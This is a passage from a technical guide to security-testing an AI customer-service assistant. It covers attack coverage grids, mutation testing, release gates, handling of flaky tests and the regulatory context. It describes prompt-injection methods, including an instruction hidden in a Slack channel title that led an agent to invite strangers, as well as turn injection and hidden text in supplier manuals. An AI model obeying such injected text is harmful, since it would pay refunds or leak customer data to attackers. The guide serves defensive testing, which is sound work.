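Coverage can also be measured against the set of paths from where outsiders' text enters to an action that could do harm. *AgentLens* (2026) describes an auditing tool that lists these paths automatically. The tool builds a graph of an agent, including the permission checks and human approvals that might stop an attack, and traces candidate paths from entry points to security-critical operations. It then drops any path that lies entirely within another, and keeps only one where several share an entry point, an operation and the same weaknesses.

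The shop is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the reviewers settle on four routes: the first message of a ticket, a later message in a conversation that began harmlessly, a supplier's manual, and a staff note with a customer's words pasted into it. Each route could lead to a refund, an email or a displayed reply, which makes 12 paths. The 24 attacks use first messages and manuals, so they cover 6 of the 12. A path should count as covered only if the attack text reached the model on at least one run.

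Some entry routes are easy to overlook. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated attacker that targets agents. In one attack, it hid an instruction in the title of a Slack channel. The channel contained no messages, but the agent took email addresses from the channel's metadata and invited the strangers they belonged to. If the shop's document search passes a manual's file name to the model along with the text, the file name is a fifth route and the coverage denominator rises to 15.

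### Attacker goals against techniques

A grid with attacker goals as rows and techniques as columns shows which kinds of attack a set of tests leaves out. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used one to audit public benchmarks. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro read 932 research papers on attacks against language models and extract every attack that works on a model in use rather than in training. They merged the resulting 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted them into 507 types. Only 401 types occur in the papers. The researchers added the other 106 as placeholders for attacks they considered plausible.

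The grid has four goals, taken from STRIDE, and six techniques, defined by the defence each one bypasses. The table gives the number of attack types in each cell and the benchmarks that test it. HarmBench (H) tests whether models produce harmful text, while InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) test agents that use tools.

| Goal | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images or sound | Indirect injection | Model internals |
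|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78, H in part | 108, H | 125, H | 53, H in part | 0 | 13 |
| Misuse of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, I and A | 0 |
| Theft of information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, I and A | 13 |
| Disruption of service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 without the cells that HarmBench covers only in part. Three further benchmarks added none. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, so the paper's claim that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common is true only of HarmBench compared with the other two.

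No benchmark in the audit tests disruption of service, although published attacks of this kind can be severe. One attack made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens as normal, and another cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. An attack like the first would increase the shop's token bill.

The same benchmarks cover 25% of cells but about 80% of attack types, because most known attacks fall into the few cells that the benchmarks test. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, since a cell may hold few types only because few people have studied it. But the classification into cells is also uncertain. When Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 attacks, it put about one in five in a different cell. The grid also contains no attack types under theft of information by indirect injection, although two of the benchmarks have dedicated tests for that cell.

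A team should therefore draw its own grid from its threat model. The shop can drop the column for model internals because its attackers have no access to the hosted model. Suppose it keeps five goals:

- a refund on an expired order
- customer data emailed to a stranger
- a reply with an image link that leaks data
- another customer's details in a reply
- a very long and expensive run

It also lists six techniques: overriding instructions, false authority, encoding, hidden text, role-play and forged tool results. The 24 attacks combine the first three goals with the first four techniques, so they cover 12 of 30 cells, or 40%.

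Counting techniques is better than counting prompts or names. If the shop sent 500 rewordings of a forged staff decision, it would have tested one technique. GCG, the best-known method for computing strings of gibberish that defeat safety training, appears in the audited papers under 29 different names, so a team could record 29 attacks after trying one. PIAtlas, a classification introduced in *SoK* (2026), sorts prompt injections only by how the attacker constructs the instruction. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, and a team using it measures coverage by the classes it has exercised.

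### Success rate and coverage together

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) argues that testers should report technique coverage alongside the attack success rate. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a test that leaves out the technique a system handles worst overstates the system's security, however hard the tester tries with the others. The paper cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker used only turn injection, which imitates the formatting of a conversation, the model withstood it in 36%. The general attacker could also have used turn injection, but evidently didn't use it enough.

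An attacker can succeed in more tests but find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. He and colleagues count a vulnerability as distinct if it has a new combination of consequence, injection method and place of injection. When their attacker only refined promising attacks, it succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. When it only looked for new attacks, it succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. When it did both, it succeeded in 52.4% and found 96.

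Defences can also rank differently by attack success rate and by the number of distinct vulnerabilities they remove. In He and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, the PI-Guard filter lowered the success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON, which looks for suspicious actions by rerunning steps with the user's request masked, lowered it only to 51.0%. Yet Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities and PI-Guard 12.5%. A team that looked only at the success rate would have picked PI-Guard without knowing that it left more vulnerabilities in place.

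Damianakis and Psounis define technique coverage as the share of techniques that succeeded at least once. This is useful for comparing attackers, but a high figure is bad for the system under attack. The shop needs two columns, one for techniques tried and one for techniques that worked. With only the second, a technique that failed 300 times would look the same as one that nobody tried.

### Combinations of features

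An attack may work only when several features are combined, such as hidden text in a manual written in German. If the shop's customers write in three languages, there are 4 routes × 5 goals × 6 techniques × 3 languages = 360 combinations. The 24 attacks, all in English, cover 6.7% of them. The same tests covered 40% of the grid of goals and techniques and 50% of the paths, so a coverage figure means little without its denominator.

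Combinatorial testing reduces the work by requiring only that every pair of values occur together in some test. The shop has 119 such pairs, for example "manual" with "German". It needs at least 30 tests because there are 5 × 6 = 30 pairs of a goal and a technique, and each test can cover only one of those 30.

Thirty tests are also enough to cover every pair of values at least once. The tester numbers the values of each feature from zero and writes one test for each combination of goal and technique. The route number is the remainder when goal + technique is divided by 4, and the language number is the remainder when technique + 2 × goal is divided by 3. For instance, the test for goal 3 and technique 2 uses route 1 and language 2.

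A set of tests that covers every pair of values can still miss combinations of three. There are 72 combinations of a route, a technique and a language, and 30 tests can include at most 30 of them, so the German manual with hidden text may well be missing. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 120 tests.

At the 3 cents per run that Bhardwaj paid, running all 360 combinations 300 times each would cost about $3,240, so the shop might run them all. The method becomes necessary when there are more features. One of the restaurant assistants that Sorokin and colleagues tested had 13 features, which gave 11,664,000 combinations.

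*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to harmful requests. Its tool combined 14 topics, 6 writing styles and 5 persuasion techniques, and a language model wrote three prompts for each of the 420 combinations. These 1,260 prompts produced nearly twice as many unsafe answers as the same number of prompts from a fixed public dataset. The increase ranged from 22% on Llama 3 to more than 100% on most of the seven models, all from 2023 and 2024.

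It isn't clear how much of this gain came from covering the combinations. The model that wrote the prompts was also given examples that had already produced unsafe answers, and in one version it could search the news. Searching raised the number of failures on Llama 2 from 21 to 54 with the same combinations. Ugarte and colleagues didn't test the same prompt-writing model with topics and styles chosen at random.

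Sorokin and colleagues came closer to that comparison. They tested six models for unsafe answers, using ASTRAL, random combinations, and a set designed to cover combinations of four features. ASTRAL found more failures than the other two on only two of the six models. Their own tool, STELLAR, searches for failures by scoring each answer, keeping the feature combinations that came closest to a failure, and mixing and altering them to make new tests. Across their studies, it found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods.

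Finding more failures didn't always mean finding more kinds of failure. When the researchers grouped the unsafe answers by similarity, random testing had reached at least as many groups as STELLAR on five of the six models. On Mistral 7B, random testing reached 92% of the groups and STELLAR 82%. STELLAR did better only on GPT-5-Chat, the hardest model to break, where it reached 98% of the groups and random testing 96%. The shop could sensibly run the 30 pair tests first, so that it looks everywhere once, and then search around whatever succeeded or came close.

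### Tools, paths, states, boundaries and models

The measures so far describe what the tester sends. Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* also measures what the agent does in response, along five dimensions. The last column of the table gives invented results for the shop.

| Dimension | Calculation | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools the agent used / tools available | 2 of 3 (67%): no test led to an email |
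| Decision paths | Distinct sequences of actions observed / estimated total | 40 of about 52 (77%) |
| States | 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct states observed and λ the number expected | 50 observed, 50 expected (63%) |
| Boundaries | Extreme parameter values tried / all extreme values | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Models | Models tested / models the agent should support | 1 of 2 (50%): the backup model is untested |

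The figure for tools shows why attack tests alone are insufficient. If the model follows none of the attack instructions to send an email, the email service never runs, and the tests miss any fault in it. A harmless version of the test that requires sending an email would exercise the service.

Nobody knows how many decision paths an agent could take, so AgentAssay borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in a forest. If the tests produced d distinct paths, of which f₁ occurred once and f₂ occurred twice, then

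estimated total = d + f₁² / (2 f₂)

With 40 paths, 12 of them seen once and 6 seen twice, the estimated total is 40 + 144/12 = 52. If a new test then finds a path that no earlier test took, the estimate rises to 41 + 169/12, or about 55, and coverage falls from 77% to 74%. It falls even though the tests have improved, because the new path is also evidence that more remain undiscovered.

The figure for states depends on λ, which the team chooses. If the shop had expected 100 states, the same 50 would have scored 39%. The boundaries are the smallest and largest values a parameter accepts, so the shop itself would have to add the 100-euro refund limit, which is the value most worth testing.

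Bhardwaj combines the five figures by multiplying them and taking the fifth root, which gives about 60% for the shop. If any dimension is zero, the result is zero, so high scores elsewhere can't hide a complete gap. A programmer can't tell what to do next from the 60%, but can from a specific result such as "no test led to an email". Bhardwaj proposes that higher coverage goes with finding more faults, but the paper's experiments don't test this.

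All five figures come from stored traces, and the shop can also compare its test traces with those of real customers. A path that appears daily in live use but never in the tests is an obvious candidate for the next test.

### Removing a control on purpose

A test can exercise a control without detecting that the control is broken. The direct way to find out is to break the control and see whether the test fails. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project whose operator said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The project deliberately recreated past failures and confirmed that the matching checks failed. The case study also found that several backup monitors had checked only whether intermediate steps occurred, not whether a usable backup existed.

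Programmers call the systematic version mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and run the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of faulty copies on which at least one test fails, excluding copies whose change does not affect behaviour. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) adapts this to systems where several agents pass work to one another. It defines fourteen kinds of change, including one that relaxes a tool restriction so that the system silently allows a sensitive operation.

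Suppose the shop has moved its refund limit into code and now displays images only from approved sites. The tester removes one control at a time from a copy of the system:

| Control removed | Test that fails |
|---|---|
| 100-euro limit in the refund service | F3: a 150-euro refund goes through |
| Customer filter in the document search | F2: a note about another customer appears |
| List of approved image sites | F4: the browser requests the attacker's image |
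| Rule that sends refunds to staff when the fraud classifier is offline | F3: the service pays by default |
| Employee's approval of a supplier's first upload | None |

The score is 4 out of 5. The shop had counted F6 as covered, but its tests did not detect that the last control was missing, because the F6 tests edit an existing manual and the employee approves only new ones.

Controls that depend on the model's behaviour take more effort to test. If deleting the warnings in the system prompt raises an attack's success rate from 1% to 5%, the tester needs about 300 runs of each version to detect the difference reliably, by the formula for comparing two measured rates. Overlapping controls can also hide each other's effects. If a refund attack fails both because the model refuses and because the fraud classifier scores the request as suspicious, removing only one of these controls doesn't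 change the result. The tester has to keep one disabled while testing the other.

Bhardwaj counts a fault as caught if the verdict changes, if the pass rate shifts significantly, or if the agent behaves differently, for instance by using other tools. The last criterion is too loose for security. An assistant without its refund limit might write longer replies, and a tool that detected only the change in length would count as catching the fault. The shop should count a removed control as caught only if a security test fails. Even a perfect score would cover only the controls that exist, since testers can't remove a check on email addresses that the programmers never wrote.

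### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Successful attacks also provide some evidence about the ones the team hasn't found. Suppose the tester collects 200 successes and sorts them into 12 types by cause, and 6 of those types occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next success will be of a new type is

types seen exactly once / all successes = 6 / 200 = 3%

This is the Good–Turing estimate. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on wartime work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The estimate compares each of the 200 successes with the other 199. For 6 of them, no other success is of the same type, so 3% of the successes would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest.

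The estimate is rough when it rests on six cases, and it depends on how finely the tester divides the types. It gives the share of future successes that would be of a new type, not the number of types still missing. If two of the 12 types occurred exactly twice, the formula for decision paths gives 12 + 36/4 = 21 types in total. Nine would remain undiscovered. All nine would be rare in this kind of search, but any of them might still empty the refund account.

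The method also assumes that all observations are independent draws from a single distribution, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states in its definitions. A tester who keeps reworking whatever succeeded last violates this assumption and gets many successes of a few familiar types, which makes the estimate misleadingly low. The 200 successes should come from a search that doesn't adapt to its own results.

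An attacker who searches differently violates the assumption more thoroughly. The 3% applies to further successes found by the shop's method. If the tester wrote English tickets and the attacker edits German manuals, the attacker is drawing from a different distribution, and its most common type may be one the tester never saw. Results from He and colleagues suggest how large the difference can be. Against the same agent on AgentDojo, two published attack tools succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests, while ASPIRE succeeded in 52.4%. The older tools only reworded injected text for fixed tasks. ASPIRE could also choose its goal, where to inject the text, and the user's harmless request. This made its task easier, but real attackers also choose their own goals.

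### Reporting what nobody tested

OWASP tells teams to set minimum coverage before testing begins. For an agent, they should state which layers they will test (the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure and any communication between agents), to what depth, and with how many attacks. For a document search, they should list the sources, search settings and access boundaries. Teams must then report every category they didn't test, because OWASP treats a gap in coverage, such as an untested route into the document index, as a finding and doesn't assume that the untested part is safe.

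This rule makes it harder to raise a percentage by shortening the list. If the shop decides not to test staff notes, it has to record that decision, give it a severity and name someone to accept the risk. ASPIRE's reports similarly mark each combination as confirmed, partial, failed or untested, and don't count failed attacks as proof of security.

Suppose the shop has run its original 24 attacks in depth and the 30 pair tests more lightly. Its coverage statement could read as follows.

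| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| **Scope** | One named version of the assistant, with its prompts, tools and fraud classifier. All six findings have at least one test. The attacks cover 4 entry routes, 5 goals, 6 techniques and 3 languages. Communication between agents does not apply, as there is only one agent. |
| **Depth** | Every pair of route, goal, technique and language occurs in at least one attack. The tests include at most 54 of the 360 full combinations (15%). They detected the removal of 4 out of 5 controls. |
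| **Runs** | 300 valid runs of each of the 24 attacks. 10 valid runs of each of the 30 pair tests, too few to rule out a success rate of 26% for any one of them. One run of each test that doesn't involve the language model. Up to 20 attempts on each of 40 frauds. |
| **Gaps** | No test of the approval for new manuals. No attack through file names or images. No test of the backup model. Most combinations of three or more features untested. No check of the classifier's training data for poisoning. |

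Each gap then goes into the list of findings with an attacker, a route and a severity. The missing test for new manuals probably comes first, since a supplier can upload a manual at any time. Testing the backup model can wait only if the shop is sure the model never answers customers.

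## Placing the tests in the build and release process

The shop can't run every test after every change, because its full set of attacks takes thousands of runs and a programmer who has fixed a typo on the contact form wants an answer within minutes. The team therefore assigns its tests to stages. Quick tests with repeatable results run all the time, and slow ones run when the shop is about to rely on the result.

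### Which tests run at which stage

| Stage | What starts it | What runs | What a failure stops | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | A programmer submits any change | 60 control tests, once each, without the language model | Merging the change into the shared code | The programmer |
| Assistant change | A new prompt, tool, permission, model or search setting | The control tests, plus 8 attacks and 8 harmless counterparts, 10 runs each | Merging the change | Whoever made the change |
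| Nightly | The clock | 24 attacks and 30 pair tests, 10 runs each; 24 counterparts, 5 runs each | The next release, until somebody has explained the failure | The tester on duty that week |
| Release | A proposal to release a version | 24 attacks, 300 runs each; 30 pair tests, 10 runs each; 24 counterparts, 25 runs each | The release | The product manager |
| Production | The clock, once a day | 5 attacks, 10 runs each; 5 counterparts, 2 runs each | Automatic refunds and emails | The engineer on call |

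The control tests include the 150-euro request to the tool gateway and the search for another customer's notes. When one fails, the defect is almost always real, and the programmer who caused it still remembers the change.

The shop needs the second stage because the assistant can become less secure without any change to its code. One added instruction lowered a Claude Code evaluation score by 3%. This stage works only if the prompts and tool permissions are in the same repository as the code. If a manager can edit the system prompt on an administration page, those edits won't start the tests. In its security controls for AI, Microsoft also tells teams to keep prompts under version control and record the reason for each change.

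It is hard to decide when to test the document index because suppliers edit their manuals all day. The shop can test a new way of splitting or ranking documents as it would a change to the assistant, and leave new manuals to the nightly run. Neither run will catch a malicious manual because the tests use the team's own attacks, so a filter or an employee has to detect a supplier's hidden instruction.

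The fraud classifier changes only when the shop retrains it or adjusts its score threshold. The evasion test for F5 and the checks for poisoned data run whenever either happens, and again before a release.

For the small set of 8 attacks, the tester picks at least one attack for each critical or high finding that involves the model, then adds the attacks that came closest to succeeding in the last full run.

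Tests in production are necessary because the company that hosts the model can change it without notice. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), an international technical specification, says it is essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically once a system is in use. The shop runs its daily sample of tests with invented customers, orders and email addresses that it controls, so a successful attack only moves money between the shop's own accounts.

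The sample is small, but it detects large changes quickly. If a new model version raises the success rate of one of the five attacks from zero to 10%, ten runs a day have a 65% chance of revealing the change on the first day and an 88% chance by the second. If the rate rises only to 1%, it takes about a week to reach a 50% chance.

If a failure occurs in production, it is too late to block the release because customers are already using it. The engineer on call therefore needs a switch that sends every refund and outgoing email to an employee for approval. The team should test that switch before an incident.

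### What the tests cost

At the average of 3 cents per run that Bhardwaj paid, a month might look like this:

| Stage | Runs each time | Times a month | Runs a month | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant change | 160 | 20 | 3,200 | $96 |
| Nightly | 660 | 30 | 19,800 | $594 |
| Release | 8,100 | 2 | 16,200 | $486 |
| Production | 60 | 30 | 1,800 | $54 |
| Total | | | 41,000 | $1,230 |

If the assistant's long prompts bring the price to 20 cents per run, the total becomes $8,200.

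The staff time spent checking alarms may cost as much as the model. About 34,300 of these runs are attacks. If 1% of them raise an alarm that somebody has to check, and each check takes five minutes, the shop needs nearly 29 hours a month, which costs about $1,140 at $40 an hour.

Waiting time matters too. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) found that each additional test added about 6 seconds when the tests ran one after another. At that rate, the 160 runs for a change to the assistant would take 16 minutes, and the 8,100 for a release would take 13.5 hours. With 20 tests running in parallel, the release set would take about 41 minutes, provided the model's provider allows that many requests at once.

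The nightly runs make up almost half of the total, and the shop can also count some of them toward the 300 runs that each attack needs before a release. If the configuration doesn't change in the two weeks before the release, the nightly runs from those weeks supply 140 of the 300. The shop can't be sure that the hosted model didn't change in that time, so it should still do a good share of the 300 runs just before the release.

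### What to record so that somebody can reproduce a failure

A programmer who receives the message "attack 17 succeeded" can't do much with it. For every run, the test program should save:

- the model name it requested, the version the provider reported, the time, and settings such as temperature
- the full prompt, including the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools
- the tools available and the permissions of the account that used them
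- the passages that the document search returned, and the version of the index
- the versions of the application code and the fraud classifier, and the limit on the classifier's score
- the version of the test, any random seed, and the judge's model and prompt
- the whole conversation, every tool request, and the resulting payments and emails

In Maiorano's system, standard monitoring software collected most of this during the run, including each request's path through the agents and its token count, with negligible delay.

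A language model may respond differently to the same input even when the test record is complete. Reproducing a failure therefore means restoring the recorded configuration and finding that the attack succeeds about as often as before. This becomes impossible once the provider withdraws the model, leaving the saved conversation as the only evidence. The saved conversations also contain working attacks, so the shop should restrict access to them.

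### When sound builds fail

Suppose the suite grows to 200 tests that involve the language model, and each wrongly fails on 1% of builds (a build is one assembled version of the application). The chance that a sound build passes all of them is 0.99^200, or 13%. The gate therefore stops 87% of sound builds. For the gate to stop only 5%, each test could wrongly fail on at most about one build in 3,900.

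*Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) notes that tests with inconsistent results interfere with continuous integration and reduce developers' trust in testing. A programmer who has seen many false alarms will probably dismiss the next alarm.

An alarm is true if the attack caused a payment, even on only one run in a hundred. False alarms come from errors in the testing, such as the judge classifying a refusal as a promise or another test having already refunded the order.

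Teams usually handle flaky tests in conventional software by retrying them. The build system reruns a failed test, perhaps twice, and accepts the build if any attempt passes. That is tolerable when a pass shows that a function works and the failure came from a slow network. In a security test, however, a failure means that an attack succeeded. The attack works even if it fails on both reruns, so accepting the build discards the result the team was looking for.

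The table compares several rules, using the same 200 tests and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each run. In the last column, one of the 200 attacks really works half the time. For the rules that include checking alarms, the check is assumed to be always right.

| Rule | Sound builds stopped | Vulnerable builds stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at any alarm | 87% | 93%, mostly because of false alarms |
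| Retry each failed test twice and accept any pass | 0.02% | 13% |
| Pool the results and stop at six or more alarms | 1.6% | 3% |
| Check each alarm and stop if one is true | None | 50% |
| Run each test ten times, then check each alarm | None | 99.9% |

With retries, the gate would let through about seven in eight vulnerable builds. It would miss even more when the attack succeeds less often. An attack that works 10% of the time would make the test fail three times in a row only once in a thousand builds, yet an attacker with 25 attempts has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once.

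Testers can safely confirm an alarm by checking the payment records or the transcript, rather than by rerunning the test. Further runs are useful afterwards to estimate how often the attack works, but they can't cancel a confirmed success. The test program may repeat only invalid runs, and it should count them, because a crash caused by an attack can be mistaken for a network failure.

With this approach, ten runs of 200 tests produce about 20 false alarms per build, which is one more reason to detect success from payment records wherever possible. Using a language model to dismiss alarms based on the tests' code is a poor way to save time. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* evaluated three models on a similar task and found that they struggled to recognise flaky tests from their code alone.

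Pooling combines the results of many tests into one decision. This hides a single serious vulnerability, because one successful attack barely changes the total. Pooling works better when the tests are interchangeable and no single failure is serious. For instance, the shop might pool the harmless counterparts to its attack tests and stop a build if the assistant mishandles noticeably more of them than the previous version did.

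AgentAssay includes an inconclusive verdict, which suits tests that measure a rate when there are too few runs to decide. During the day, a change with an inconclusive result can go through, with more runs scheduled for that night. Before a release, an inconclusive result on a critical or high finding should stop the release. Otherwise, the team will be tempted to reduce the number of runs to avoid failures.

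### A release gate in use

Maiorano followed one automated release gate for four weeks, through 38 runs and more than 20 releases. The gate tested a marketing analysis assistant that divided its work among eight agents and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its language model. The assistant was used internally and had not yet been released to outside customers. Each change to the main code triggered a run of a question bank, which grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. Most were ordinary requests, some invited the assistant to invent facts, and others were prompt injections or attempts to extract personal data.

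| Measure | Requirement | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Research conversations that kept their context | At least 90% | 100% |
| Time within which 95% of responses arrived | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
| Answers citing a source, where the task needed one | At least 80% | 50–100% |

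The gate promotes a build that meets all five requirements, rolls back a build if any measure falls below 70% of its requirement, and holds any other build for human review. It promoted 36 builds, rolled back 2 and held none. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only half of the relevant answers cited a source.

Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate removed. Without the measure for citing sources, the gate would have promoted both bad builds. This is weak evidence that the measure is useful, because the only sign that those builds were severe failures is that the measure rejected them. Removing the safety measure changed no decisions.

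One possible reason is that, in the published results, the safety score changed only when the question bank did. It was 97% in all eighteen runs with 59 or 86 scenarios, 98% in all four with 88, and 96% in all eight with 106. Over four weeks of changes, versions given the same tests always got the same score. The safeguards may have behaved identically, or the score may have been too coarse to show a difference. The study's pseudocode sends each scenario once per run, so an attack that works 10% of the time would usually have gone unnoticed.

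The 95% requirement would also be unsafe for the shop. If one of the 24 attacks it tests caused a refund every time and the other 23 always failed, the assistant would pass 95.8% of its safety tests and the gate would promote it.

A team that copies the pseudocode should correct it first. It treats higher values as better for every measure, including response time, so it would roll back a build that answered in under 10.5 seconds and accept one that took a minute. The decisions in the study evidently came from a different version, since many of the promoted builds answered in under 10.5 seconds.

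Two people who didn't know the gate's verdicts also judged 60 individual test cases, 20 that had failed and 40 that had passed. They agreed with the automated verdicts on 67% and 63% of the cases, and the second person's agreement was no better than chance. Sixteen of the 20 failures were for slowness, which nobody can see in the text of an answer. More worryingly, a language model that judged the same cases rejected 9 of the 40 passes for problems such as invented product features and answers that broke off midway.

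Maiorano acknowledges that the study covers a single system, that the team wrote its own questions, and that the growing question bank makes runs hard to compare. The study also doesn't compare the gate with other methods. It shows that a team can run such a gate on every merge, since the median run took under seven minutes, but it provides almost no evidence that the gate catches security regressions.

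Maiorano cites a related project in which a committee of language models tests an application and votes on the findings. The committee detected regressions with an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a single model. Voting may suit quality testing, but in a security test the majority could overrule the only model that detected the attack.

### Tools for running the tests

The team doesn't have to write all of the test software itself, because open-source tools can run some of the tests. Promptfoo runs test cases that a team lists in a configuration file, which suits the checks on each change to the assistant. Garak scans a model by sending it known attacks, which suits a broad nightly check. PyRIT, Microsoft's Python Risk Identification Tool, is a kit for building attacks, including conversations in which another model writes the attacker's messages, so it suits the deeper tests before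 a release. The tools' roles overlap, so a small team could start with one.

Microsoft recommends PyRIT for red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers to find failures. In one of Microsoft's examples, an online retailer uses PyRIT to generate attacks on its chatbot and evaluate the replies at each model update, and adds a broader exercise every month. Microsoft also names the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library for evasion attacks, which would suit the shop's fraud classifier better than any tool that sends text.

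The team has to supply the tool with goals and detections from its own test cases, as with public collections of attacks. Otherwise the tool will report how often the assistant says something that looks forbidden but fail to detect the refund.

### Deciding whether to release

The shop still has to make a decision based on the results. It sets the conditions for that decision before it sees the results, and applies them to each attack separately.

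| Severity | Findings | Condition for release | Who may allow an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | F3, F6 | Every control test passes, and no attack has a confirmed success in 300 valid runs | Nobody: the team repairs the fault or removes the tool |
| High | F1, F2, F4 | The same | The head of the department that would bear the loss, for up to 30 days |
| Medium | F5 | The whole 95% interval for the evasion rate is below 5% | The product manager, for up to 90 days |

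The harmless counterparts need a condition too, such as a success rate of at least 95%.

Sometimes the shop will want to release despite a failure. The classifier currently fails F5, but keeping back an unrelated repair to the website wouldn't make it any better. The product manager can accept the risk for a limited time, with a record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Risk** | A fraudster can alter requests until the classifier lets them through. 11 of 40 succeeded within 20 attempts. |
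| **Temporary control** | The refund service pays no more than 30 euros without an employee's approval. |
| **Owner** | The head of payments, by name |
| **Expiry** | 28 February 2027, or earlier if losses from refund fraud exceed 2,000 euros in a month |
| **After expiry** | The gate stops every release until the classifier passes or the owner signs a new record based on new tests. |

The owner should be someone who answers for the losses and can pay for the repair, and a tester can do neither. The expiry date forces a new decision, and it works best if the gate reads it directly from the record, because a calendar reminder is easy to postpone.

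The team should also review its accepted risks together. Suppose it accepts a failure of F1 because the fraud classifier will stop most undeserved refunds, and accepts a failure of F5 because the language model applies the returns policy. Each decision relies on a control that is recorded as broken in the other. ISO/IEC lists risk acceptance as a legitimate way to treat a risk, but warns that treating one risk can increase another.

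The same person shouldn't build the system, judge the test results and approve the release. For new models, Microsoft asks for the security team to review them and the business owner to sign off, with separate permissions for developers, reviewers and those who deploy. In a team of four programmers, the best available option may be to have a second person read the test failures before signing off.

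Urgent repairs need their own rule, or people will bypass the release gate. If the assistant is down on a Saturday, the team might release a repair after running only the control tests and the small set of attacks, keep automatic refunds switched off, and run the full set by Monday.

### Standards for the tests

The specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software testing standards to AI systems. An organisation that claims to follow the specification must test according to part 2 of that series and document the tests according to part 3. Part 2 describes test processes at three levels. In the shop, the organisational level would cover the general rules on severity and exceptions, the test management level would cover the plan for a particular release, and the dynamic testing level would cover preparing and running the tests.

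The specification adds two kinds of testing to the usual sequence, normally between unit testing and integration testing. Data quality testing examines the data behind a model, and model testing examines the model itself. The shop can do both for its fraud classifier, but only model testing for the hosted language model.

A team chooses its tests according to risk. The specification assesses each risk by combining its consequences with its likelihood, a method Microsoft rejects for large AI systems. The team can reconcile the two positions by treating any attack that a motivated person could repeat as likely.

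ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a companion document on red teaming, is still in preparation. It will cover how to plan, carry out and report red-teaming exercises, and how to fit them into a system's life cycle. The project dates from April 2025, and the German standards institute's project page still listed it as a registered work item in August 2026. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, on systems that answer text prompts with text, builds on part 7 and is also unfinished. A contract that requires "ISO-compliant red teaming" therefore cannot refer to a finished document in this series.

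### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. They must also perform consistently throughout their life, which is hard to demonstrate with a single test before launch.

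These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The amended text on EUR-Lex sets two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems whose purpose puts them on the Act's list of high-risk uses. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarises the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.
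- **2 August 2028** for systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. For other systems, the version history from the test records may help show whether and when the design changed.

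The shop's assistant answers questions about kettles and pays refunds, so it probably isn't high-risk. A similar assistant that decided who receives a public benefit probably would be. Separate duties apply to companies that provide general-purpose models, which may include the host of the shop's model. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists August 2025 as the start of those duties and August 2026 as the start of their enforcement. The duties don't make the shop's own prompts, tools or permissions safer.

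Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but does not specify an acceptable attack success rate or number of test runs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

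A European standard is meant to supply some of the missing detail. CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282) has been open for comment since May 2026 and may still change before its planned publication in January 2027. It has chapters on when in the life cycle to test, what to assume about an attacker's knowledge, red teaming, and acceptance criteria. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standard can also apply to systems that are not high-risk, so the shop could use it as a checklist.

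### The file an assessor needs

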